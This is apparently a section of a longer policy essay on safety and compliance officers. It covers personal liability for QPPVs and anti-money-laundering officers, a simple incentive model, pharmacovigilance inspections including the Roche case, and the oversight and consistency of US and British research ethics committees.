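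If an employee commits one of the main monitoring offences, the employer is guilty of it too. But *The Human Medicines Regulations 2012* make an individual guilty of a company's offence only if they are a director, secretary or "other similar officer" who consented to it, connived at it or caused it by neglect. That probably excludes a QPPV four levels below the board.

For some other offences, including those on advertising and child-resistant packaging, prosecutors can charge whoever caused the company's breach. The company can then avoid conviction by proving that it took all due care and that the other person was at fault. Safety monitoring offences aren't among these, so a company can't use this defence to shift blame for its monitoring failures onto its QPPV.

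Germany's Medicines Act allows fines of up to €25,000 for administrative offences, according to the translation published by the legal database juris. Most of the safety-monitoring offences are failures by the company, such as not having a monitoring system, a master file or a graduated-plan officer. Authorities can also issue fines for breaches of certain separate ordinances, which may cover the officer's own work.

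The German criminal provisions apply to "any person". LawEuro's *Penal provisions and provisions on administrative fines. Medicinal Products Act* (2021) lists a penalty of up to three years in prison for putting an unsafe medicine on the market, and one to ten years in particularly serious cases, such as endangering the health of many people. Someone who does it negligently faces up to a year in prison or a fine. But it is usually the company's managers who put a medicine on the market, and the safety officer may have objected.

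German courts can also punish people for failing to act. In the *Ledersprayurteil* (1990), a case about a leather spray, the Federal Court of Justice (BGH) held that makers and distributors of a dangerous product must prevent it from causing harm, if necessary by recalling it. Those who culpably fail to do so can be guilty of causing bodily harm. A prosecutor might try to extend the ruling to an officer who hid injury reports, but it did not concern safety officers, and an officer without the power to order a recall would have a good defense.

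There seems to be no published case of a court or regulator punishing a QPPV personally for doing the job badly, whether in Germany, elsewhere in the EU or in the UK. The same is true of Germany's graduated-plan officers. An authority could have imposed a small fine without publicising it, but a QPPV who looked for precedents would find little reason to fear punishment.

### Thomas Haider at MoneyGram

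Regulators have punished anti-money-laundering officers, who hold a similar post that the law requires at many financial firms. The officer works for the firm, watches for customers or agents using it for crime, and reports suspicions to the authorities. The firm often earns fees from the transactions the officer is supposed to question.

Thomas Haider was the chief compliance officer of MoneyGram, an American company that transfers money between customers through a network of shops and other outlets. *Acting Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Settlement Of Bank Secrecy Act Suit*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, describes what he admitted about the period from 2003 to May 2008.

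MoneyGram's fraud department, which Haider oversaw, proposed a policy in 2006 and 2007 for disciplining or dropping outlets with a high risk of fraud. The sales department objected, and the company never adopted the policy while he worked there. In April 2007 the fraud department recommended dropping some outlets in Canada. It gave Haider and other senior managers spreadsheets on 49 outlets that accounted for about 58% of reported fraud on MoneyGram transfers to Canada over six months. One man, who later pleaded guilty to fraud-related crimes, owned or ran four of the outlets. Those four had drawn 150 fraud reports and cost customers more than $300,000.

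Haider had "ultimate authority" to drop an outlet over fraud, but after the sales department pushed back, he left the vast majority of the 49 outlets open. He had also organised the compliance programme so that the analysts who reported suspicious activity to the government generally didn't see the fraud department's counts for each outlet.

In December 2014, the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) set a $1 million penalty for MoneyGram's former chief compliance officer, according to Steptoe's *Former MoneyGram CCO Settles with FinCEN and US Attorney's Office*. He settled in May 2017 for $250,000 and a three-year ban from compliance work at any money transmitter. According to CM Trade Law's *A $250,000 Settlement with FinCEN Puts AML Compliance Officers in the Cross-Hairs* (2017), this appeared to be the largest penalty FinCEN had ever imposed on an individual, and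 the first it had sought from an individual for mismanaging an anti-money-laundering programme.

Haider's case is a strong argument for personal liability, since he had the power to block and his staff had done the analysis for him. But he didn't use that power, because the sales department objected. The public account doesn't include what he expected to happen to him if he overruled it. He could reasonably have expected an argument with his colleagues that week, whereas a FinCEN penalty would have been the first of its kind, and it didn't come for another seven years.

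### Steven Smith at Sonali Bank

In February 2011, Steven Smith became both compliance officer and money laundering reporting officer at Sonali Bank (UK), a small bank serving the Bangladeshi community. The regulator had found serious weaknesses in the bank's controls the year before. The bank had planned 19 fixes, and nine were still unfinished when Smith took charge of them.

The Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2016) describes an overstretched man. Besides his two main posts, he was the bank's data protection officer, managed and trained his department's staff, and did some company secretarial work. He also took and typed up the minutes of board meetings, which could last a full day. At one point his department had reviewed 17 trade finance files when the bank's procedures required 75. He had no time to visit the branches.

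Smith's authority was also patchy. He reviewed the paperwork for every new account, and staff needed his approval for high-risk transactions, but the bank's auditors found that staff hadn't always asked for it and that the manual didn't define "high risk". When he sampled trade finance deals, he let the department he was checking choose the sample.

The FCA accepted that Smith had too little support from senior management and only partial control over his resources. It punished him mainly for failing to tell anyone how bad things were. In his annual reports for 2011 and 2012, he said that his resources were adequate. Year after year he called the small number of suspicions that staff reported to him "surprising", but he didn't investigate. When a director asked about it in January 2013, he replied that branch staff were fully aware of their responsibilities. The bank's later review of its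 files produced 243 further reports. The auditors had given the bank's governance their worst rating in 2012 and 2013, yet Smith said in his 2014 report that none of the issues "were considered significant".

The FCA fined him £17,900, reduced from £25,600 because he settled early, and barred him from both kinds of post at any regulated firm. The ban was probably the heavier penalty, because an employer might find a way to make up for a fine but can't lift a ban.

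According to the FCA, an officer without management's support could still have raised concerns with the board or its committees, asked the auditors to investigate, requested outside advice, described the problems in the annual report, or gone to the regulator in confidence. None of these steps requires a large staff or the power to overrule anyone. Although Smith could not have fixed the bank alone, he could have stopped reassuring the directors. The penalty therefore seems fair, but it would have been much less fair if he had warned them and they had done nothing.

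The chief executive, Mohammad Prodhan, received a lighter penalty than Smith, although the FCA found that he had failed to oversee Smith's function properly or give it adequate resources. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reports that the regulator decided in May 2018 to fine him £76,400. According to another law firm, Willkie (2022), he eventually received only a public censure, partly because nearly ten years had passed since the misconduct. The FCA maintained that a fine would have been appropriate. Smith, the overworked subordinate Prodhan had left short of staff, was fined and lost his profession. Smith had settled early while Prodhan's case dragged on, which explains some of the difference, but the result is unlikely to encourage chief executives to hire more compliance staff.

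### When a frightened officer blocks

A small model helps to show what liability can and can't do. It is only an illustration, and the numbers are invented. Suppose an officer must either block a release or let it through. Blocking has a career cost, such as a lost promotion. Letting a harmful product through may bring a sanction, but only if the harm occurs and a regulator holds the officer responsible. An officer who thinks only of their own interests blocks when

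chance of harm × chance of being held responsible × sanction > career cost.

Suppose an officer would face a sanction of 500 if held responsible for harm, has a 50% chance of being held responsible if harm occurs, and would suffer career damage of 100 for blocking a product. The officer blocks only if the chance of harm is above 40%, because at 40% the expected sanction (0.4 × 0.5 × 500) equals the career damage. They would therefore let through a product with a one-in-three chance of hurting someone. Halving the career damage lowers the threshold to 20%.

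| Sanction | Chance of being held responsible | Career cost | Officer blocks when the chance of harm is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50% | 100 | above 40% |
| 500 | 50% | 50 | above 20% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 100 | above 20% |
| 500 | 10% | 100 | never high enough |
| 10,000 | 50% | 5 | above 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 50% | 0 | anything above zero |

In the fourth row, even if harm were certain, the expected sanction would be only 50, less than the cost of blocking. QPPVs may be in roughly this position, since a heavy penalty has little effect if nobody expects regulators to impose it. Haider may have been in the same position in 2007.

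The last two rows show the opposite problem. Suppose the public would lose 1,000 from a harmful release and 100 from any blocked release, because people go without something useful. The public would want the officer to block only when the chance of harm is above 10%. An officer who faces a sanction of 10,000 and no career cost will block a product with a 1% chance of harm. This spares the public an expected loss of 10 but causes a loss of 100.

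If blocking does the officer no harm, even a tiny sanction makes them block everything with any risk. If it does some small harm, the size of the sanction matters. With a career harm of 5, a sanction of 500 makes the officer block anything with a risk above 2%, and a sanction of 10,000 lowers that threshold to 0.1%. This is a reason not to combine complete protection from dismissal with ruinous sanctions, unless somebody else can quickly lift a mistaken block.

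Real officers also care about the people who might get hurt, so they will often block sooner than the model predicts. They may misjudge the chance of harm, and no sanction will make them act on a danger they haven't noticed.

### Liability for failing to warn

The model includes only two choices for the officer, but Smith also had the option of warning someone. Suppose a clear written warning fully protects the officer from the sanction but annoys colleagues, which the officer counts as a loss of 20. With the original numbers, the officer will now warn whenever the chance of harm is above 8%, whereas they would have blocked only above 40%.

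This suits an officer who can't block anything. A QPPV can't veto sales but can send evidence to the regulator, so it would be reasonable to punish them for hiding a danger, but not because the company carried on selling the drug. It is less suitable for an officer like Haider, who can block. If an officer loses 20 by writing a memo and 100 by blocking, and the memo fully protects them, they will always write the memo and never block. Someone with the power to stop a danger should therefore face some liability for failing to use it.

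The rule also has to cover officers who avoid learning about problems. Part of the case against Haider was that he had seen the spreadsheets, so another officer might decide it is safer not to ask for them. The FCA addressed this by faulting Smith for failing to make enquiries as well as failing to pass on warnings.

### Effects on behaviour and recruitment

When FinCEN settled with Haider, its acting director argued that holding him personally accountable strengthened the compliance profession. The settlement doesn't show whether that is true. Smith worked under rules that made him personally answerable to the regulator, yet he told the board that all was well. But both men's cases became public because they had failed. An officer who closed a crooked outlet for fear of a fine would never appear in a press release, so enforcement cases tend to make liability look less effective than it is.

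There is little direct evidence on how personal liability affects recruitment, but good candidates may turn the job down, especially at the firms that most need them. A careful applicant who looked at Sonali in 2011 would have seen a bank with known failings and an unfinished repair plan, and might well have gone somewhere safer. Those who take the job may be people who don't understand the risk or don't plan to look very hard for problems.

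Removing liability wouldn't necessarily fill the posts either. Sweden's safety representatives aren't liable for mistakenly stopping work, yet union members there said that fear of falling out with managers and colleagues still puts people off the role. In the model, this deterrent is closer to the harm to an officer's career than to the sanction.

The model gives a reason to reduce the career cost before raising the sanction. Doubling the sanction and halving the career cost both lower the threshold from 40% to 20%, but they affect the officer differently. Suppose a product has a 30% chance of harm. Under the original numbers, the officer lets it through and faces an expected penalty of 75. Under either change, the officer blocks it, losing 100 if the sanction is doubled or 50 if the career cost is halved. Only halving the career cost therefore makes the post more attractive than it was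 before.

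## Inspections and penalties behind the officer

Personal liability gives a safety officer a reason to speak up, but managers can still ignore the warning. They are more likely to listen to a QPPV who says the company is breaking the rules if an inspector might soon check, and if the company could then be fined or lose a licence.

### How inspectors choose and check a company

National regulators carry out the inspections, and EMA coordinates them for companies whose medicines have an EU-wide licence. EMA's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module III* (2014) distinguishes routine inspections, which regulators schedule in advance, from "for cause" inspections, which they start when they suspect a problem. A complaint, late reports of side effects, or a broken commitment in a risk management plan can prompt a for-cause inspection. Regulators expect to announce most inspections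 so that the right people are available, but they can arrive without warning if notice would defeat the purpose.

Inspectors are supposed to examine the QPPV's position directly. In a routine inspection, they can check whether the QPPV has access to the master file, performance figures and audit reports, and assess the QPPV's "ability to take action to improve compliance". In a for-cause inspection, they may also examine how much the QPPV knew about the problem. The 2012 regulation does not define "sufficient authority", but an inspector can ask a QPPV what they last tried to change and whether they succeeded.

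Regulators choose which companies to inspect partly by risk. The risk factors include a subcontracted QPPV and a change of QPPV since the last inspection, so a company that removes its QPPV is somewhat more likely to be inspected. That is a poor substitute for protection against dismissal, but it might make a company hesitate.

EMA's *Annual report of the Pharmacovigilance Inspectors' Working Group for 2024* (2025) records 59 inspections in 2024 under the programme for companies with EU-wide licences for human medicines. Of these, 52 took place at the site of the QPPV or the master file, so inspectors often work in the same building as the officer.

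### From a finding to a fine

The UK regulator, MHRA, sorts what its inspectors find into three grades. A critical finding is a fault that harms patients, may endanger public health or seriously breaks the law. A major finding is a fault that could harm patients or breaks the law less seriously, and a minor one shouldn't affect patients. The company may comment on the findings, then must draw up a plan to correct the faults and stop them recurring. Regulators can ask for progress reports and inspect again.

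Inspectors can raise the grade of a fault that a company leaves uncorrected. According to the *Pharmacovigilance Inspection Metrics Report* for 2021–22, one company had failed to submit regular safety reports on two active substances, and inspectors graded the fault as major. When they returned, they found reports missing for four substances and graded the fault as critical.

If a company still doesn't comply, regulators can, under EMA's guideline, send a warning letter, publish the company's name, recall a product, suspend a licence, impose a fine or refer the case for criminal prosecution. They can also delay new licences until the company has fixed the problems. For a company about to launch a profitable drug, that delay could easily cost more than a fine.

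The EU has its own power to fine under Regulation 658/2007, usually called the Penalties Regulation, which Mrs Justice Carr (2014) explains in *Roche Registration Ltd v Secretary of State for Health*. The European Commission can fine the holder of an EU-wide licence up to 5% of its EU turnover in the preceding year. The offences include failing to record or report serious adverse reactions, but the failure must have significant implications for public health, affect more than one member state or otherwise involve the EU's interests. EMA investigates and writes a report, and the Commission decides whether to impose a penalty. The company can see the file, have a lawyer and refuse to give answers that would amount to an admission.

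Because the company pays it, this fine strengthens the QPPV's argument with the finance department, which a fine on the QPPV would not do.

### The Roche case

In 2012, MHRA inspectors made a routine visit to the British site of Roche, a Swiss drug company. In June, EMA announced that Roche had identified about 80,000 reports during the inspection that it had never assessed. The reports came from a programme Roche sponsored to support American patients taking its medicines. Nobody had determined whether they described suspected side effects that European regulators needed to know about. Some of the reports dated back to 1997, according to Drug Discovery News' *EMA acts on alleged deficiencies in Roche's reporting of medicines safety*.

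The reports included 15,161 deaths. Manufacturing Chemist's *Regulators probe Roche over drug safety reporting* (2012) noted that nobody knew whether the patients' illnesses or the drugs had caused them. Many of the patients were probably already very ill, since the medicines came from Genentech, Roche's American subsidiary, which makes cancer treatments. Roche said the errors were unintentional, and EMA said it had no evidence so far of harm to patients. According to Pharmafile, Roche had apparently also failed to report about 600 serious events from clinical trials.

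| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 2012 | MHRA reports the faults |
| October 2012 | EMA opens an infringement procedure covering 19 medicines |
| October–November 2013 | MHRA inspects Roche again in the UK, and Genentech in the United States |
| April 2014 | EMA sends its first report to the Commission |
| July 2014 | The High Court in London rejects Roche's challenge to the second inspection |
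| July 2015 | The Commission returns the file to EMA for more investigation |
| December 2015 | The Court of Appeal also finds that MHRA acted lawfully |
| July 2016 | EMA sends its final report to the Commission |
| December 2017 | The Commission closes the case without a fine |

This appeared to be the first investigation under the Penalties Regulation, so Roche and the regulators had no precedent to follow. Roche told the court that it was content with ordinary inspections, but it objected that MHRA had used the 2013 inspection to gather evidence for a quasi-criminal case without properly saying so. Roche argued that this had denied it the chance to take legal advice and use its right to silence. It also argued that EMA's requests to MHRA for information had no proper legal basis. Arnold & Porter (2014) add that Roche accused MHRA of judging the company's earlier conduct by newer rules.

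Roche challenged the lawfulness of an MHRA inspection and lost in both the High Court (Monckton Chambers, *MHRA acted lawfully in inspection of pharmaceutical company, rules High Court*, 2014) and the Court of Appeal (Monckton Chambers, *Medicines Regulator’s Inspection of Roche was lawful, says Court of Appeal*, 2015). The Court of Appeal also confirmed that MHRA could lawfully pass its material to EMA.

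If Roche had won, inspectors might have had to warn companies at the start that their answers could lead to a fine, and staff with a lawyer beside them would probably have said less. Even without such a warning, a possible fine of 5% of turnover makes it riskier for employees to be frank with an inspector. Regulators need that frankness to find faults, so heavier penalties can make inspections less effective.

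In *Infringement procedure against Roche*, EMA announced that it had finished its second inquiry after assessing Roche's additional data and finding no important new safety concerns. None of the licences changed, and EMA told patients to keep taking the medicines as advised. EMA's *European Commission closes infringement procedure against Roche* reported that the Commission was satisfied with the company's corrections. Roche told the Commission in writing that it had "accepted all the inspection findings". The UK regulator, MHRA, inspected Roche again in May 2018, according to an MHRA inspection list.

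### What Roche's QPPV could see

EMA's announcements in 2014, 2016 and 2017 don't mention Roche's QPPV, and the Penalties Regulation makes the information in the procedure confidential. The announcements therefore don't show whether the QPPV knew about the American programme, or had asked for its reports and been refused.

Roche had not put the reports into its global safety database (Wise, 2012, *European drug agency criticises Roche for failing to report adverse reactions and patient deaths*). A QPPV searching that database for deaths would not have found them, although doctors may have sent in some of the same cases separately.

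Weeks after the MHRA's report, new EU guidance recommended that QPPVs have access to their company's database at any time. Such access wouldn't have been enough at Roche, because the QPPV would also have needed to know that the programme existed and was collecting information about patients' health.

Inspectors later found the same gap elsewhere. The *Pharmacovigilance Inspection Metrics Report* for 2016–17 describes a company whose central safety department could not tell which patient support programmes were under way. MHRA graded the failure as critical. Under EMA's guidance, companies should be able to produce a list of these programmes, partly so that the QPPV can oversee them. An inspector can ask the marketing department for the list even if the QPPV has never thought to ask.

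### Repaired but not fined

The case looks like a success if the aim was to fix the problem. A routine inspection exposed reports that had gone unread for as long as 15 years. Roche repaired its system, EMA checked the missing data, and no patient had to change treatment. A fine would have punished Roche for a failure that, as far as anyone could tell, had not concealed an important danger, though nobody could have known that before reading the reports.

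The procedure looks much weaker as a deterrent, because it took more than five years and ended without a fine. Another company could reasonably conclude that, if caught by inspectors, it can avoid a penalty by cooperating and fixing the problems.

Suppose a hypothetical company with EU sales of €2 billion saves €3 million a year by not assessing the reports from a patient programme. Inspectors have a 10% chance of noticing in any year, and the maximum fine is €100 million. If the company considers only the fine, ignoring the reports is profitable unless it expects at least a 30% chance of the maximum once it is caught (10% × 30% × €100 million = €3 million). After a first case that ended without a fine, it has little reason to expect a chance that high.

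The calculation leaves out other consequences for Roche. The company had to repair its system, go through inspections in two countries and pay lawyers for years, while newspapers connected its name with 15,161 deaths. A company's board may well fear such consequences more than an uncertain fine.

Some evidence suggests that Roche's experience didn't deter every company. The *Pharmacovigilance Inspection Metrics Report* for the year from April 2013 records two critical findings by MHRA about failures to collect safety information from patient support programmes. Earlier inspections had already identified both failures, so the companies had been warned themselves, while Roche's case was still open, and had not fixed the problem. The two findings don't show that the problem was becoming more common, because inspectors had probably started looking harder for it.

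The two views of the case differ mainly on what Roche would have done without the threat of a fine. Roche made its repairs under that threat, so the repairs aren't evidence that the threat was unnecessary. The inspection clearly was necessary, since the reports had gone unassessed for years before it. This evidence supports regular inspections more strongly than large fines.

American authorities have been more willing to fine companies. GlaxoSmithKline received what Pharmafile called a "huge fine", mainly for promoting the antidepressant Paxil for unapproved uses, but partly for failing to report adverse events for its diabetes drug Avandia. It is therefore hard to say how large a fine the missing safety reports alone would have brought.

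### How often inspectors criticise the QPPV's position

MHRA publishes more detail about its inspections than EMA does. Its reports are the best available measure of how often inspectors find fault with a QPPV's oversight or authority, though the categories changed over time. The latest report listed in MHRA's *Pharmacovigilance inspection metrics, 2009 to present* covers the year to March 2022.

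| Year | Inspections | Critical findings | Major | Minor | Findings on the QPPV or oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–14 | 56 | 19 | 192 | 172 | 1 critical and about 8 major, on the QPPV |
| 2016–17 | 37 | 6 | 150 | 84 | 1 critical and 7 major, on oversight generally |
| 2019–20 | 22 | 5 | 76 | 46 | 2 minor, on oversight including the QPPV's role |
| 2021–22 | 32 | 6 | 72 | 91 | No separate count |

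The last column omits minor findings for the first two years. In 2021–22, the QPPV's role fell under a broad category called the quality management system, which accounted for 42 of the 169 findings.

The *Pharmacovigilance Inspection Metrics Report* for 2019–20 put only 2 of 127 findings in the category that includes the QPPV's role. One explanation for such low numbers is that most QPPVs have the authority they need. Another is that inspectors record the consequences of weak authority under other headings. If a QPPV can't get a warning leaflet updated, the inspector may record only an outdated leaflet. MHRA acknowledges that it sometimes classifies a finding by the symptom. For example, it counted the critical finding from 2017–18 about a QPPV with inadequate oversight as a failure of risk management.

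The second explanation probably accounts for a good part of the low figures, but there's no way to tell how much. MHRA also picks companies to inspect partly because they seem risky, so its figures don't describe the average company.

The individual cases are more useful than the totals. In 2016–17 the critical finding on oversight concerned a company that didn't have a QPPV continuously available. The company had also lost access to its own safety records after changing contractors, and had failed to cooperate with the inspectors. Major findings on oversight rose from one to seven that year. Some were for failing to support the QPPV, particularly when the QPPV worked for an outside firm. One company neither told nor consulted its outside QPPV when it acquired significant licences or handed critical safety work to another contractor.

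EMA's guideline says only that a company *should* tell the QPPV about an acquisition, but the inspectors treated the failure to do so as part of a major finding. They have done the same with study protocols. The *Pharmacovigilance Inspection Metrics Report* for 2018–19 lists QPPVs' failure to review and sign off protocols among the common faults in safety studies, and the next year's report mentions it again. Inspections therefore give the guideline's recommendations more practical force than their wording suggests.

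That force has limits, because major findings are routine. In 2016–17, 36 of 37 inspections produced at least one, so a manager may see a major finding as a normal part of being inspected. Critical findings were much rarer, at about one for every six inspections.

EMA's 2024 figures for human medicines are similar. The ten inspections that its committee for human medicines requested led to 87 findings, none of them critical, and the QPPV was not among the three most common subjects. The QPPV was among the top three for veterinary medicines, but that result is based on only five requested inspections.

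### How an inspector helps the officer

Suppose a QPPV discovers that the sales department runs a telephone helpline for patients and that nobody checks the calls for reports of side effects. The QPPV asks for two people to check them. The head of sales replies that there is no money and that patients mostly call about deliveries. The QPPV has no right to a budget, so without an outside regulator the calls could remain unchecked.

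The prospect of an inspection means the refusal might have consequences for the company. The QPPV can make the request in writing, and EU law requires the company to keep records of how it investigates safety concerns. An inspector can ask for those records and ask the QPPV whether they have been able to fix the problems they know about. The head of sales has to weigh two salaries against a critical finding, a repair plan, another inspection and perhaps a delay to the company's next licence. The QPPV doesn't have to threaten to call the regulator, because inspectors may come anyway.

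A case from 2021–22 shows how inspections could help with staffing. A company was about to launch a medicine that needed strict controls on distribution and a programme to prevent pregnancies among patients. It planned to base these controls on those for a related product it already sold. Inspectors found serious failures in the existing controls, which the company blamed on a lack of resources. The inspectors had no assurance that the system could cope with the extra work, so they made a critical finding. Any employee who had been asking for more staff could now cite the regulator's written finding.

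That inspection also covered the controls for the new product before its launch. MHRA carried out three of its five inspections of such controls before the products went on sale in the UK, so an inspector can sometimes intervene in time to prevent harm. MHRA doesn't say in its report whether the company postponed its launch.

An officer's leverage also depends on managers expecting an inspection reasonably soon, because a manager who expects to change jobs before the next inspection has little reason to worry about what it will find. MHRA carried out 56 inspections in 2013–14 but only 18 in 2018–19, partly because companies' monitoring systems had become more complex and took longer to check. The number reached 32 in 2021–22, after MHRA moved to narrower inspections.

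Inspectors also need the original evidence. In 2018–19 one company gave them incomplete and contradictory lists from its safety database, so they couldn't verify how it handled reports of harm. The year before, another company sent MHRA inaccurate reports on its safety measures and did not fully disclose the failures it knew about. Inspectors caught both problems and made critical findings in each case. An inspector who also questions the QPPV can compare the company's version with a second account, if the QPPV is willing to contradict their employer.

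The QPPV is responsible for the system under inspection, so an inspection can expose the QPPV's own failures. A QPPV who warned managers about a problem in writing has every reason to show the inspector the warning. But one who overlooked the problem, or told the board that everything was fine, has as much reason as the managers to keep it hidden. Inspections therefore most help officers who have already raised their concerns inside the company.

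Inspections also help more with disputes about procedure than with disputes about whether a medicine is safe. An inspector can establish that nobody read the helpline reports, and can insist that someone does. But if the QPPV has read them and thinks the medicine is too dangerous to sell, the inspector can't settle that argument by checking the company's procedures. That question is for the regulator's scientific assessors.

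## What studies of ethics committees show

Before researchers try a drug, device or operation on people, an ethics committee judges whether the likely benefits justify the known risks and checks what the researchers plan to tell the participants. Americans call these committees institutional review boards, or IRBs. Many belong to the university or hospital whose research they review. Like a QPPV, they are checking their own institution, but an IRB can refuse to approve a study.

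The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programmes for Congress. Its report *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) traces the US system of ethics committees to the Tuskegee study. From 1932 the US Public Health Service followed hundreds of African American men, some with syphilis and some without. Penicillin was the standard treatment by 1943, but the researchers didn't offer it to the men who needed it until the press exposed the study in 1972. Two years later, Congress required institutions seeking federal health grants to have their research on people reviewed.

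### A refusal that officials can't reverse

An institution's officials may reject a study that its IRB has approved. But under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Review by Institution*, they "may not approve the research" without the IRB's approval. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the same rule for trials of the products it regulates, and eCFR's *Review by institution* showed it was still in force in June 2026.

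Suppose a university president wants a cancer trial that would bring in $20 million, but the IRB thinks the dose is too high. The president can ask the researchers to lower the dose and apply again, but can't authorise the trial over the IRB's objection. If the IRB approves the trial and the president thinks it would embarrass the university, the president can still cancel it. Because the trial needs both approvals, the IRB has a true veto. Its veto is broader than the European batch certifier's, because an IRB can reject a whole project on its own judgement of the risks.

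IRBs can also stop research that has already begun. As HHS's *Inadequate IRB Records* explains, an IRB must have authority to suspend or end its approval of a study that breaks its requirements or that has been associated with unexpected serious harm to participants. IRBs review the riskier studies at least once a year, but otherwise they depend heavily on researchers and sponsors to tell them about harm. Of the six independent boards that GAO interviewed, only two routinely visited research sites. Two of the others expected the sponsor to watch the sites and report any problems.

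An IRB needs at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone with no other connection to the institution. The outsider doesn't have to be present for a vote. Members cannot review studies in which they have a conflicting interest. The rules cover research that the federal government supports and trials of FDA-regulated products, so they may not apply to a private organisation testing a new surgical technique with its own money.

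### Members with ties to industry

A committee's veto is worth less if its members take money from the companies whose studies they review. Campbell and colleagues surveyed members of institutional review boards (IRBs) at American academic institutions in 2005. *Financial Relationships between Institutional Review Board Members and Industry* (2006) reports that 36% had a financial tie to industry in the year before the survey. About 15% had seen their IRB consider a study from a company they had ties with or from one of its competitors.

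Relias Media's *Many IRBs may not know member interest conflicts* reports that about a third of the members with such a conflict said they had voted on the study, whereas IRB chairs thought that none had. The chairs may not have known. A third of the IRBs didn't require voting members to disclose their ties to industry, and a quarter had no written policy on handling them.

Campbell and colleagues repeated the survey in 2014 and published the comparison in *Industry Relationships Among Academic Institutional Review Board Members* (2015). Among members with conflicts, the share who didn't always disclose them fell from 45% to 20%, as GAO notes. But 25% still voted, and 32% didn't always leave the room during the discussion.

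Members were describing their own behaviour, so the true figures may be worse. The surveys also can't show whether a conflicted vote ever changed a decision or harmed anyone. In the first survey, most members said they had never thought a colleague's ties had improperly affected a decision. This is only mildly reassuring, because a member who doesn't know about a colleague's consulting fees has no reason to suspect that the fees had any influence.

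### A fake device and three real boards

The most direct test of whether IRBs stop dangerous research was a sting. Kutz (2009), in *Human Subjects Research*, told Congress that GAO investigators had invented a medical device company, a researcher with a forged medical licence, and a device to help women heal after surgery. They sent a vague plan for testing the device on people to three commercial IRBs.

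Two of the boards asked questions that the investigators lacked the expertise to answer. One asked for the results of animal tests mentioned in the plan. The other asked for the diagram on which the surgeon would record incisions. A member of the second board later called the proposal the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board" and said the board had voted unanimously to reject it.

The third board voted unanimously to approve the trial and described the device in its minutes as "probably very safe". The investigators had falsely told the board that the FDA had already cleared the device for sale, and nobody there checked the FDA's public database. The board asked only for minor edits, including a consent form written at a fifth-grade reading level. ProPublica's *Reports Show Weaknesses in Oversight of Clinical Trials* identified the board as Coast IRB, of Colorado. Coast, which later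 closed, said it had believed that its members' professional credentials protected the system.

This test comes closer than the surveys to measuring protection from harm, because the proposal was dangerous and two of the three boards would have kept it away from patients. But three boards are far too few to estimate how common either response is, and the investigators had picked boards with light paperwork requirements. The investigators also set out to deceive the boards, and none of the three questioned the forged licence.

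The split matters because a company can look for a more lenient board. *Members of the Same Club*, an interview study of how American IRBs handle conflicts of interest, discusses this practice, known as "IRB shopping". Suppose that two-thirds of boards would reject the fake device, as in GAO's small test, and that a company could try three boards without mentioning earlier refusals. If the boards decided independently, there would be about a 70% chance (1 minus two-thirds cubed) that at least one would approve. An officer's refusal at Boeing had the same weakness when a manager could find another engineer to sign.

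GAO also set up a fake IRB, with invented officials, a mailbox for an address and advertisements promising "Fast Approval!" The health department registered the board through an online form. A real company asked it to approve adding a clinic to a trial involving invasive surgery, and five other companies enquired. The investigators turned the application down and destroyed the documents. Because the surgery trial was privately funded and involved no FDA-regulated product, the fake board could have let the clinic start without registering with anyone.

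### Boards that charge for review

Commercial boards are called "independent" because they aren't part of the organisation doing the research. They reviewed 25% of American research on investigational drugs in 2012 and 48% by 2021. Private equity firms have invested in the industry, and mergers have produced two large companies, WCG and Advarra. Like a QPPV hired from a contractor, a commercial board doesn't answer to the client's managers but does want the client's repeat business.

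In *Should Society Allow Research Ethics Boards to Be Run As For-Profit Enterprises?*, a debate published in 2006, Lemmens and Elliot argued that commercial boards have a fundamental conflict of interest. The opposing side replied that no data linked a board's profit status to the quality of its reviews, and that some commercial boards seemed at least as good as university ones.

People interviewed for GAO's 2023 report were similarly divided. Some praised the training and resources of boards backed by private equity. Most of the experts worried that an emphasis on speed or profit might make these boards less attentive to harm. Federal rules bar individual members with conflicts from reviewing a study, but they don't require a board to manage the conflict that arises when its parent organisation profits from approvals. Five of the six independent boards in GAO's sample voluntarily barred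 people involved in the company's business operations from serving as board members.

Inspection results offer only a weak comparison of how well boards make decisions. Between 2010 and 2021, the FDA found faults serious enough for official action in 7% of its inspections of independent boards, compared with 4% of inspections overall. But the most common serious faults were inadequate minutes and missing written procedures. A board with poor minutes may still have made good decisions, and Coast recorded its mistake clearly in its minutes.

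Inspections are also rare. The health department's Office for Human Research Protections completed 88 in those twelve years, or about seven a year, and each year it inspected less than 1% of the boards it oversees. The FDA completed about 133 a year. According to GAO, an FDA review completed in 2024 found that independent boards handled about half of the clinical research the agency regulates but made up less than 5% of the boards it chose to inspect. The FDA now plans to inspect each independent board at least once every five years.

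### How often committees disagree

Ethics committees more often change research by asking for revisions than by refusing it. British committees can give a favourable opinion, an unfavourable one, or a provisional one with a list of things to fix. In *Can an ethics officer role reduce delays in research ethics approval?*, a study of about 1,400 British applications in 2012 and 2013, committees gave favourable opinions to between 26% and 33%. *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review* (Trace and Kolstoe, 2017) reports that provisional opinions are the most common. A low refusal rate therefore wouldn't show that a committee was weak, because researchers who know it can refuse have good reason to make the changes it wants.

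Researchers have tested whether ethics committees agree by sending the same proposal to several of them. For *Research ethics committee decision-making in relation to an efficient neonatal trial* (2016), Gale, Hyde and Modi submitted a trial plan to 12 British committees, whose members didn't know that others were reviewing it. The trial would compare stopping premature babies' milk feeds during blood transfusions with continuing them. Hospitals already did both, and nobody knew which was safer. The researchers planned to use opt-out consent, enrolling every eligible baby unless the parents objected.

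Nine committees eventually approved the trial and three rejected it, all because of the opt-out consent. Eleven asked for changes to the documents. Trace and Kolstoe analysed two exercises in which English committees reviewed real proposals that had already been through the review system. One proposal was for a trial of Chinese herbal medicine for recurrent urinary infections, and the other was for a study of boxes designed to let newborns sleep safely beside their parents.

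The last column of the table gives the chance that two randomly chosen committees reached different verdicts. If each committee had decided by tossing a coin, that chance would be 50%.

| Proposal | Committees | Verdicts | Chance that two disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeding during transfusions | 12 | 9 favourable, 3 unfavourable | 41% |
| Herbal medicine | 15 | 9 provisional, 6 unfavourable | 51% |
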